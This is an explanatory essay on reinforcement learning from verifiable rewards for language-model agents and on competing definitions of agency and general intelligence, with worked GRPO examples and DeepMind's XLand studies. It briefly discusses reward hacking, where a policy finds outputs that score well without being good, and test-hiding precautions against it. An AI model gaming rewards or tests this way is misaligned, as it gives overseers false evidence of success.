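# Does scaling reinforcement learning on task completion produce general agency, and is general agency the same as general intelligence?

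## How is a language model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Since the mid-2020s, AI laboratories have applied it to large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They give the models tasks whose success a computer can check, such as repairing a program or finding a product in an online shop. This is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), or more plainly, task-completion reinforcement learning. Laboratories now build hundreds of thousands of these tasks, and some researchers expect the training to produce an agent that can pursue almost any goal. Judging that expectation requires some knowledge of what the training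 does and does not change in a model.

### Pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in text from a very large collection. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. After enough text, the model can plausibly continue a proof, a recipe or a Python file. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports that a small model with 1.3 billion weights solved 2.9% of a set of school arithmetic problems. It solved 21.9% after training on a further 400 billion tokens of code and 150 billion of mathematics, although that training never scored it on a finished problem.

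A model that has learned to predict text about debugging is not yet good at debugging. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) starts with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion weights that had already had some training in following instructions. Before the reinforcement learning, the model fixed about 11% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software faults. Its main problem was writing commands in the wrong format. The model is small and old by current standards, but the researchers published the prompt, the tools and a sample task, which makes the process easy to follow.

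### One repair task from start to finish

The sample task comes from DeepChem, a Python library for chemistry. A user reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that a ten-row dataset still showed a size of ten after a script had removed a row. The user guessed that the fix was simple, and the accepted one adds a single line to one file.

To turn this complaint into a training task, the developers need the text of the complaint, a copy of the library from before the repair, and a test. The test builds a ten-row dataset, trims a row and checks that the library now reports nine rows. It is in a new file that the model's copy of the library lacks, so the model cannot read it and write code that only passes the test. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution against shortcuts, which is to exclude the test files that trigger the bug.

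The library runs on an isolated machine. This simulated setting is the environment, which defines what the model sees, what it can do, what happens when it acts, and how success is scored. The model can run ordinary shell commands, search files, replace a range of lines, and submit its work. Each turn, it writes some reasoning and exactly one command. Software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads before its next turn. In a sensible attempt, the model might reproduce the wrong row count with a short script, find the function that saves changed data, add a line, rerun the script, and submit. Golubev and colleagues allowed 40 turns at first and 80 later.

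One complete attempt, from instruction to final score, is a rollout. At the end, a verifier (the program, test or model that checks whether the rollout succeeded) gives a reward, here 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Nobody grades the reasoning along the way. Golubev and colleagues also penalized long rollouts. Beyond ten turns the reward falls steadily, so with a limit of 40 turns, a correct repair that takes 25 turns gets a reward of 0.5.

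Much of the work goes into making verifiers trustworthy. The same team began with 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249, discarding, among others, tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs. *CrossEnv* (2026), which describes a system for generating tasks automatically, reports a check of 100 sampled tasks. Each task's reference solution earned full marks, and solutions that left out a required operation did not in the cases tested. Such checks cannot rule out that a wrong solution nobody thought of would also pass.

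### From a score to a change in the weights

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. A language model is already a policy, because the probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model will usually act differently when it attempts the same task twice, and training uses that variation.

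Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, set out the simplest version of the update. For each rollout, the algorithm calculates the gradient, meaning the direction in which to shift the weights so that the actions in that rollout become more probable. It multiplies this by the reward, averages over rollouts, and takes a small step:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the actions)

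This works badly on its own, because the estimates are very noisy. It also helps to know whether a reward of 1 is remarkable or routine for the task at hand. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect, typically one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and compares each rollout with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

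advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts the DeepChem repair eight times and succeeds twice, with no penalty for length. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens that the model wrote in the two successful rollouts more probable and those it wrote in the six failures less probable. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. This is why Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) worry in *Explore More, Drift Less* that a single lucky rollout can dominate the update on a hard task.

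Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. A pointless directory listing in a successful repair gets the same +1.73 as the line that fixed the bug, and a correct diagnosis in a failed attempt gets −0.58. Over many rollouts, useful actions should appear in successes more often than useless ones, but this is a slow way to tell them apart, and Golubev and colleagues call this a basic weakness of the method.

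Some safeguards keep the policy from changing too abruptly. Golubev and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that, in the first stage of training, gives no further credit for making a token more probable once its probability has risen by 30% within a round of updates. The original GRPO also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then produces the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

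In the full run, the model attempted every training task ten times. The team then trained it to imitate the 6,548 rollouts that passed, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 20%. Next, the team ran more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, starting with 300 problems a round and ten rollouts per problem, which raised the score to 39%.

### Why tasks must sit near the edge of the model's ability

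If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, for mathematical problems, that only the penalty for drift then changes the weights. The model learns nothing about the task from the eight attempts, though the developer has still paid to run them.

If a model has success rate p on a task and makes n independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 25%, as in the example, the chance is 90%. It falls to 34% at a success rate of either 5% or 95%, so tasks that are much too hard or much too easy mostly waste computation.

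Developers therefore keep adjusting which problems the model trains on. Midway through training, Golubev and colleagues removed the problems that the model had never solved and those it was solving two-thirds of the time, which cut the pool from 7,249 problems to 2,028. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that automate this adjustment, including some in which one model proposes problems at the limit of what another can solve.

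Pu and colleagues argue for keeping the hard problems and enlarging the groups instead. At a 5% success rate, going from eight rollouts to 32 raises the chance that a group contains both successes and failures from 34% to 81%. They kept the hardest tasks and ran more attempts, and with this and some measures against drift, a model with 9 billion weights gained 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. So which problems are too hard for a model to learn from depends partly on how much compute is available for attempts. An alternative is to give partial credit, say for passing half the tests, so that failures can receive different scores, though Pu and colleagues warn that this can reward progress in the wrong direction.

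Reinforcement learning amplifies a model's successes, so it helps little when the model almost never succeeds, however much training it gets. The first successes then have to come from something else. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate of a model with 8 billion weights stayed close to zero on SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, even after extensive reinforcement learning. They had to train the model on expert demonstrations first.

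### Weights, context and harness

The weights stay fixed while a rollout is running. When a script prints the wrong row count and the model changes its plan, it is using the text in its context. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it ends with the session unless someone saves the text. The update after the rollout changes the weights, and that change carries over to every later task.

The repair project shows the difference. When Golubev and colleagues collected their first rollouts, they included in the prompt a worked example of an agent fixing a faulty script. They removed it once training began. The untrained model had relied on the example to use the tools properly, but the trained models could do so without it because training had changed their weights.

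The model is also distinct from its harness, the software that supplies its tools, manages its context and carries out its actions. A benchmark score measures the two together. The untrained model scored only 11% partly because its harness could not parse its commands, and a harness that could parse them might have produced a higher score with the same weights. Many developers work on the harness alone, adding memory files, libraries of saved procedures or several cooperating copies of a model. Pu and colleagues point out that these gains never enter the weights, so an improvement in a product may not be due to reinforcement learning.

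### Human preferences and board games

Before RLVR, AI labs used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to make them pleasant and safe to talk to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward is an estimate of what people would like, whereas RLVR can base it on whether a program passes its tests.

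*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used both kinds of reward. For mathematics and code, the model produced 16 answers to each question, and simple rules checked them. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had judged in place of humans. It did not use such reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Tests are harder to fool than a reward model, but developers take trouble to hide them, which suggests they think tests can be fooled too.

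This training also descends from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play Go. AlphaGo learned from wins and losses, and Liu and colleagues cite it as a case of highly specialised knowledge. It could only make moves on a Go board. A language model starts with what it learned in pretraining and acts by writing text, so developers can connect the same model to a shell, a shop or a simulated laboratory. Some older techniques still carry over, such as self-play. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent plants a bug and weakens the tests that would expose it, and a solver earns +1 for a repair that passes every test and −1 otherwise. Failed repairs become new, harder bugs for the solver to fix.

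### More compute, more tasks or more environments

Scaling up this training can mean three things. Developers can use more compute to run additional rollouts and updates on the same tasks. They can add tasks within one environment, such as another thousand bug reports for an agent with the same shell and editor. Or they can add environments that allow different actions and respond to them differently.

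*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes these distinctions, although it refers to trajectories (recorded rollouts) rather than compute. It defines an environment as an executable set of rules that cover the available actions, how the world changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within those rules, together with its constraints, starting conditions and verifier. Moving from a bug in DeepChem to one in another library changes the task, while moving to WebShop, a simulated online shop and one of the five environments that Xi and colleagues used, changes the rules and therefore the environment.

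Published figures often mix up environments, tasks and running instances. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* counts about 800,000 software tasks. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports 20,000 parallel environments for an earlier Qwen model. That is the number that ran at once, so it doesn't show how many sets of rules there were. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports both 1,000 distinct synthetic environments and 1,024 running instances at each training step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists tens of thousands of environments for software repair. Zhang and colleagues would presumably classify most of them as tasks, since a new code repository with the same tools is a new starting condition. The paper also lists 1,827 environments for general tasks, which an automated agent built along with their tools. These come closer to separate sets of rules.

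Once an environment exists, producing tasks for it takes little work. The 100 environments in *CrossEnv* yielded 51,566 candidate tasks, and building the environments took about 4,000 tokens per candidate. Models do some of this building themselves, though *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls their ability "far from perfect". DeepSeek also turns failures that its own employees report into new training environments. Counting distinct environments is harder than counting tasks. Zhang and colleagues propose a behavioural test, under which two environments count as one if an agent could not tell them apart by acting in them and observing the results, however different their code is.

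## What do "general agency" and "general intelligence" mean?

Laboratories build more training environments in the hope that a model trained on enough of them will handle settings it has never seen. Some people would call such a model a general agent, and others would also call it generally intelligent. Both terms had several meanings long before language models were trained this way, and people who disagree about what the training will produce are sometimes just using the words differently.

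### Pursuing a goal that someone else has set

In engineering, an agent is a system that is given a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, whose talk Facal summarises in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), said that in computer science the word usually means a system that performs goal-directed tasks using external tools, reasoning and up-to-date information. The model that repaired DeepChem fits this description. Its goal came from a user's complaint, and nobody told it which files to search.

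The definition of an agent is even broader in reinforcement learning theory. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, count any policy as an agent, including one that acts at random.

General agency is the capacity to pursue given goals effectively in many unfamiliar settings, over long periods and with little supervision. A system can meet some of these conditions and not others. One model might repair code in any Python library but fail to navigate an online shop, while another handles both for an hour and then loses track of the task. So it makes more sense to ask how much general agency a system has than whether it has any.

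### Agency by degrees

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give up on a single scale altogether. Chai is a computer scientist and Railton a philosopher, and they describe agency through seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
- having goals and directing its resources at them
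- estimating how valuable each available action would be
- choosing and starting an action on that basis
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring its own progress
- learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened
- doing all of this without outside control

The result is a profile of what each system can and cannot do. A sponge larva swims towards light and dodges immediate threats but cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and switch itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton are willing to call both limited agents, but not a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path as the larva.

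The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave a similar account in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), focusing on which systems could become dangerous. His components are self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their consequences, the scale of the consequences the system considers, coherence (working as a whole towards one plan), and flexibility when circumstances change. The repair agent shows some planning when it decides where to look for a bug, and some flexibility when a script prints something unexpected. Its scale is tiny, because the task is short and the reward covers nothing that happens afterwards. Coherence matters more as tasks get longer, because an agent may look competent on each day of a task even if it undoes the previous day's work.

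These lists help to locate a weakness. A deployed model that learns only in context starts each session with the same expectations, unless its harness saves notes. On Chai and Railton's account, it would score high on planning and much lower on learning, and averaging the two scores would hide the weakness in learning.

### Goals of one's own

Philosophers often mean something more demanding by "agency." Cossette-Lefebvre named three elements: interacting with an environment, adapting to it, and directing oneself. He thinks current AI systems have the first two but not self-direction, because people assign their goals. At the same symposium, Clémence Bergerot, who studies agency through reinforcement learning, required that outcomes matter to the agent itself. A reward signal is a rudimentary version of this, but the designers choose the reward.

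Chai and Railton agree that humans set most of the goals of today's AI agents and leave the agents to work out sub-goals and plans. They don't think agency has to work this way, because humans and other animals revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans.

Other accounts tie agency to responsibility. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, distinguished three levels of agency in his talk, according to Facal. Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour with some autonomy in adapting to an environment. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons, which is mostly something adult humans do. Sebo thinks moral status and responsibility depend more on intentional and rational agency than on minimal agency.

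Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency emerges from social interactions rather than being a property of an individual, and that it is inseparable from holding someone to account. The same system may therefore count as an agent in one legal or social context and not in another. They add that companies may have an incentive to call their models agentic, because this can shift blame from the developer to an opaque piece of software.

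If an agent must choose its own ultimate goals, reinforcement learning on assigned tasks looks like a poor way to make one, however many tasks the model completes. But Sebo also warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose goals depend a good deal on biology and upbringing. Whether an agent must choose its own goals would matter more for deciding who is liable when it causes damage than for predicting whether it can do unfamiliar work. The laboratories' bet is about the ability to do unfamiliar work, so it concerns agency in the engineering sense, which comes in degrees.

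### Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments

Definitions of general intelligence differ at least as much. Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what they had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

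Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. The set E contains every environment whose rules a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π collects on average in environment μ. In the repair task, where the only reward is 1 for passing the tests, V is the probability that the agent succeeds. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns reward.

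K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Collecting half the available reward in the first environment therefore adds about 500 times as much to the sum as a perfect score in the second.

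Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can take an equal average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. Weighting simple environments more heavily gives higher scores to agents that expect simple patterns.

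The measure sensibly gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because Deep Blue excels in only one environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit at least some regularity in almost any environment.

The weights are harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decision-making in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights greatly affects how the kind of agent that laboratories are training would score. If the shortest program for the DeepChem environment, including its operating system and library, takes up one megabyte, or eight million bits, then the environment's weight is 2^(−8,000,000). Success there adds practically nothing to the score, almost all of which comes from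 toy problems.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to the program's length, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable choices. But a difference of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition rather than a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses the problem of making the measure usable. People who cite the definition today tend to rely on the one-sentence version rather than the formula, and that sentence is very close to the description of general agency above.

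### Chollet: learning efficiently

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the adult can do more but the child may adapt faster. Most intelligence tests are static, which means they measure what someone can do now. A dynamic test would measure how fast someone improves when taught. Legg and Hutter treat the ability to learn as more important, and write that solving a hard problem right away reflects experience rather than intelligence. Their formula only partly reflects this view. A fast learner collects more reward in a new environment than a slow one, but an agent that knew what to do from the start collects at least as much as the fast learner.

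François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, put learning at the centre in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking account of three things. Priors are the knowledge built into the system before it starts. Experience is what it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those for which the training prepared it. Very roughly, the credit for a task works like this:

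credit = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version averages over tasks and possible courses of training, and it measures these quantities by program length, so it is no easier to calculate than Υ. Chollet included the denominator because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough hand-written rules or training data. A high score then reflects how much the developer supplied, and is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new task. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test for this kind of efficient learning. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

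### Two agents with equal scores

Suppose two agents start from the same pretrained model, and both average a reward of 0.8 in each of 1,000 environments. Agent A practised in all 1,000 environments and Agent B in only ten. Both did 5,000 rollouts in each environment they practised in, for a total of 5 million for A and 50,000 for B.

A and B score equally on these environments under Legg and Hutter's measure. Each environment adds 2^(−K) × 0.8 to both totals, and the formula has no term for training. The full sum also covers every other environment, and B would probably do better than A in the 1,001st, since it managed 990 without practice. B would then have a higher Υ, but only because it collected more reward, and a test limited to the original 1,000 would not show the difference.

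B rates far higher than A on Chollet's measure because it used a hundredth of the practice and 990 of its scores come from settings it had never encountered. A was tested only on what it had practised, so its generalisation difficulty is close to zero and it gets almost no credit. A may be just as good a learner as B, but these results provide no evidence of it.

Pretraining complicates the comparison. If each rollout contains 10,000 tokens, A trained on 50 billion tokens of practice and B on half a billion. If the model they both started from was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, and those count as experience too, A's total is only about 0.5% larger than B's, so nearly all of B's advantage has to come from generalisation difficulty. Chollet counts only information relevant to the task, which is reasonable, but nobody knows how much of the web text used in pretraining is relevant to running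 an online shop.

Someone who wants work done in those 1,000 settings has no reason to prefer B, but people who hope for general agency do, because they expect the work to change.

### Hendrycks and colleagues: a profile of human abilities

The remaining approach measures AI against people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to correlate when people take many different tests. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, 2025).

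Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this into ten domains worth 10 points each, so that 100 points means AGI. They leave out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
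| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Newer systems have overtaken both, so the scores are more useful for understanding how the definition works than for judging current AI.

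The zeros for memory storage stand out. One could test this ability by asking a model to recall a conversation from the day before, or to keep following a formatting rule the user gave it earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers compensate by putting very long documents into the model's context. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" because these can make a system look more general than it is.

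The total depends on how one combines the domain scores. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system could score 90 with a zero for memory storage and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares different kinds of average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero.

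Agency is a very small part of this definition. Planning is worth one point out of 100, which GPT-5 earned. The sample question asks for a travel schedule that satisfies several constraints. Adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses, is worth another point, which GPT-5 did not earn. No domain requires a model to work unsupervised for a day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the definition for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define some kinds of AI that would need a lot of autonomy, such as one that could acquire resources and keep itself running indefinitely. They say these could arrive before or after AGI.

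A more recent framework from Google DeepMind covers agency more fully. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. One is learning, and another is executive functions, the abilities behind goal-directed behaviour, which include planning, switching between approaches and suppressing unhelpful responses. The researchers propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, then reporting the share of people each system outperforms. So far, they have published profiles only for imaginary systems.

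Burnell and colleagues would test a complete system with its built-in tools, although they acknowledge that a model may then seem more intelligent because someone has written a better harness for it. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of external aids and think a search tool can hide a weakness in memory. The choice between these approaches could determine whether an agent that keeps notes in a file counts as having any long-term memory.

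Burnell and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and leave these tendencies out of their ten faculties. Some older definitions did not make this separation. Burnell and colleagues quote one from a 2007 book by Goertzel and Pennachin that required a system to have "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

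### Levels of AGI: a separate scale for autonomy

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that rates systems by how well they perform and how general they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the upper levels. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo reached the "Virtuoso" level, but as a narrow system. General systems from around 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below "Competent".

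Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a different scale, which runs from using AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still decide which level to use. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run shell commands unsupervised, so its autonomy can change without any change in its performance or generality.

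The framework has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five grades, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. Five grades are more useful for agents trained on a growing catalogue of environments, since most of these agents will be more general than a Go program but less general than a person. But a count of mastered tasks has the same limitation as Legg and Hutter's formula, and would rank agents A and B equally on the 1,000 environments.

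| Definition of general intelligence | Does the amount of training affect the rating? | What it implies about agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals across environments | No, only the expected reward counts | Only an agent can have intelligence, and a high score requires effective pursuit of goals. The goals may all come from outside. |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Yes, more training for the same skill lowers it | Acting well in an environment is one skill among others. An agent with many skills may rate poorly if it needed vast training to get them. |
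| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human cognitive abilities | No, though one domain tests whether the system can keep learning | Planning is worth 1 point in 100, and sustained independent work is worth none. |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties compared with a human sample | Not directly, though the tasks should be new to the system and learning is a faculty | Control of goal-directed behaviour is one faculty of ten. What a system tends to do is a separate matter. |
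| Levels of AGI: performance and generality | No | Autonomy has its own scale, and depends partly on how people deploy the system. |

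## Why would practice on many tasks produce a general agent?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes the laboratories' bet on reinforcement learning in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, although he doubts that they are right. The bet is that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments will more or less be an AGI. Practice on that scale would teach it to keep making progress on an open-ended task for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity.

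People who hold this view can admit that the training is wasteful. Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans. The optimists answer that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so what matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a session.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the bet's most prominent defender. In a February 2026 interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three. He thinks pretraining, reinforcement learning and what models learn within a session may be enough to get there.

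In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the more limited prediction that developers will move from a handful of training environments to thousands, and that the resulting models will adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. All three work at Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

### The analogy with pretraining

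Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change that language models did when they were trained on more varied text and began to generalise. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from roughly a billion words of what he remembers as fan fiction, and getting better at one kind of text didn't help it much with others. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and it began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. Reinforcement learning started with competition mathematics, moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks.

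The argument runs like this:

1. Pretraining on narrow text produced models that were good only at similar text.
2. Pretraining on broad text produced models that could also do things their training text did not contain.
3. Reinforcement learning is like pretraining in whatever way made breadth matter.
4. So reinforcement learning on a broad enough range of tasks will produce models that can do tasks they never practised.

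Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning was still narrow in mid-2025, producing skills that broke down outside the settings used in training. They estimate how much practice is missing. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person 50,000 hours at five minutes each, or almost six years of nonstop work. They calculate that for a laboratory to use as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, it would need tasks that add up to about 10,000 years of human work.

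The third premise is the doubtful one. The web already existed and covered most of what people write about, whereas somebody has to build each environment and a way to score it. Barnett and colleagues make this point themselves, and propose using existing software as a source of tasks. In "replication training", the model gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically. A computer can check the result against the original. This could produce an enormous number of tasks, but they would all be software tasks. Barnett and colleagues concede that the resulting models might be poor at management and at planning outside software, and doubt that this training would automate all work.

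Amodei has a similar doubt about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel suggested that anyone who worries about this can't really believe that the models generalise. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and that he is almost sure it will go far enough. The analogy doesn't show how far it will go, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a set of environments is "broad enough".

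### Learning an environment during the attempt

A second argument is that training on many tasks might change what a model learns, as well as how much. For example, an agent might train in a room with eight buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it. The agent gets six presses per visit. If it always trains in the same room, where button three works, the best policy is to press button three six times, which earns nothing in a room where a different button works.

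Now suppose there are too many rooms to memorise, each with its own working button. Always pressing button three earns an average of 6 × 1/8 = 0.75 per visit. An agent that tries the buttons in turn and sticks with the one that works earns an average of (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 2.63. Reinforcement learning should therefore favour searching, which also works in rooms the agent has never visited. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

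In general terms:

1. The training environments are too numerous for the weights to store a separate solution to each.
2. An agent can find out useful things about an environment during a rollout, while there is still time to use them.
3. Reinforcement learning finds the policies that score best.
4. So the trained agent will learn about each environment as it goes, including environments that are new to it.

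Either of the first two premises can fail. If there are only 1,000 rooms and each has a number on the door, a large network can memorise the list and earn all six rewards, which is more than it would earn by searching. If the agent gets only one press, searching earns no more than guessing.

DeepMind built a large test of whether varied practice produces general behaviour. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the test environment, XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the games. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each game has up to three players, each with its own goal. A game lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and a player receives a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal is met.

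Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by learning to imitate the best agent from the one before. The final agent had practised 700,000 games. On new games, it earned some reward in every task that a human could solve, though this required reward on only one step out of 900. On separate hand-designed tasks, including hide and seek and capture the flag, it averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible score.

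Some individual games are more informative than the averages. In one, the agent had to reach an object on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that could not arise in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may just have learned to move objects around whenever it was stuck. Even the second explanation would fit the argument fairly well, because that habit is useful in many environments.

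*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also from DeepMind, tests meta-learning more directly. The researchers added rules to XLand that the agent often had to discover for itself. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. During training, the agent, called AdA, got between one and six trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset after each trial, but AdA kept its memory of the earlier ones. The setup is similar to the room with eight buttons, but with a pool of 25 billion tasks.

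The researchers then fixed the weights and gave AdA 1,000 new tasks. It did better with more trials on over 80% of them. In one task they examined closely, it tried different combinations of objects, found one that worked, and repeated it more efficiently. On 30 tasks designed by hand, AdA improved over successive trials about as fast as human players. The humans reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the similar rate of improvement is better evidence than any comparison of final scores.

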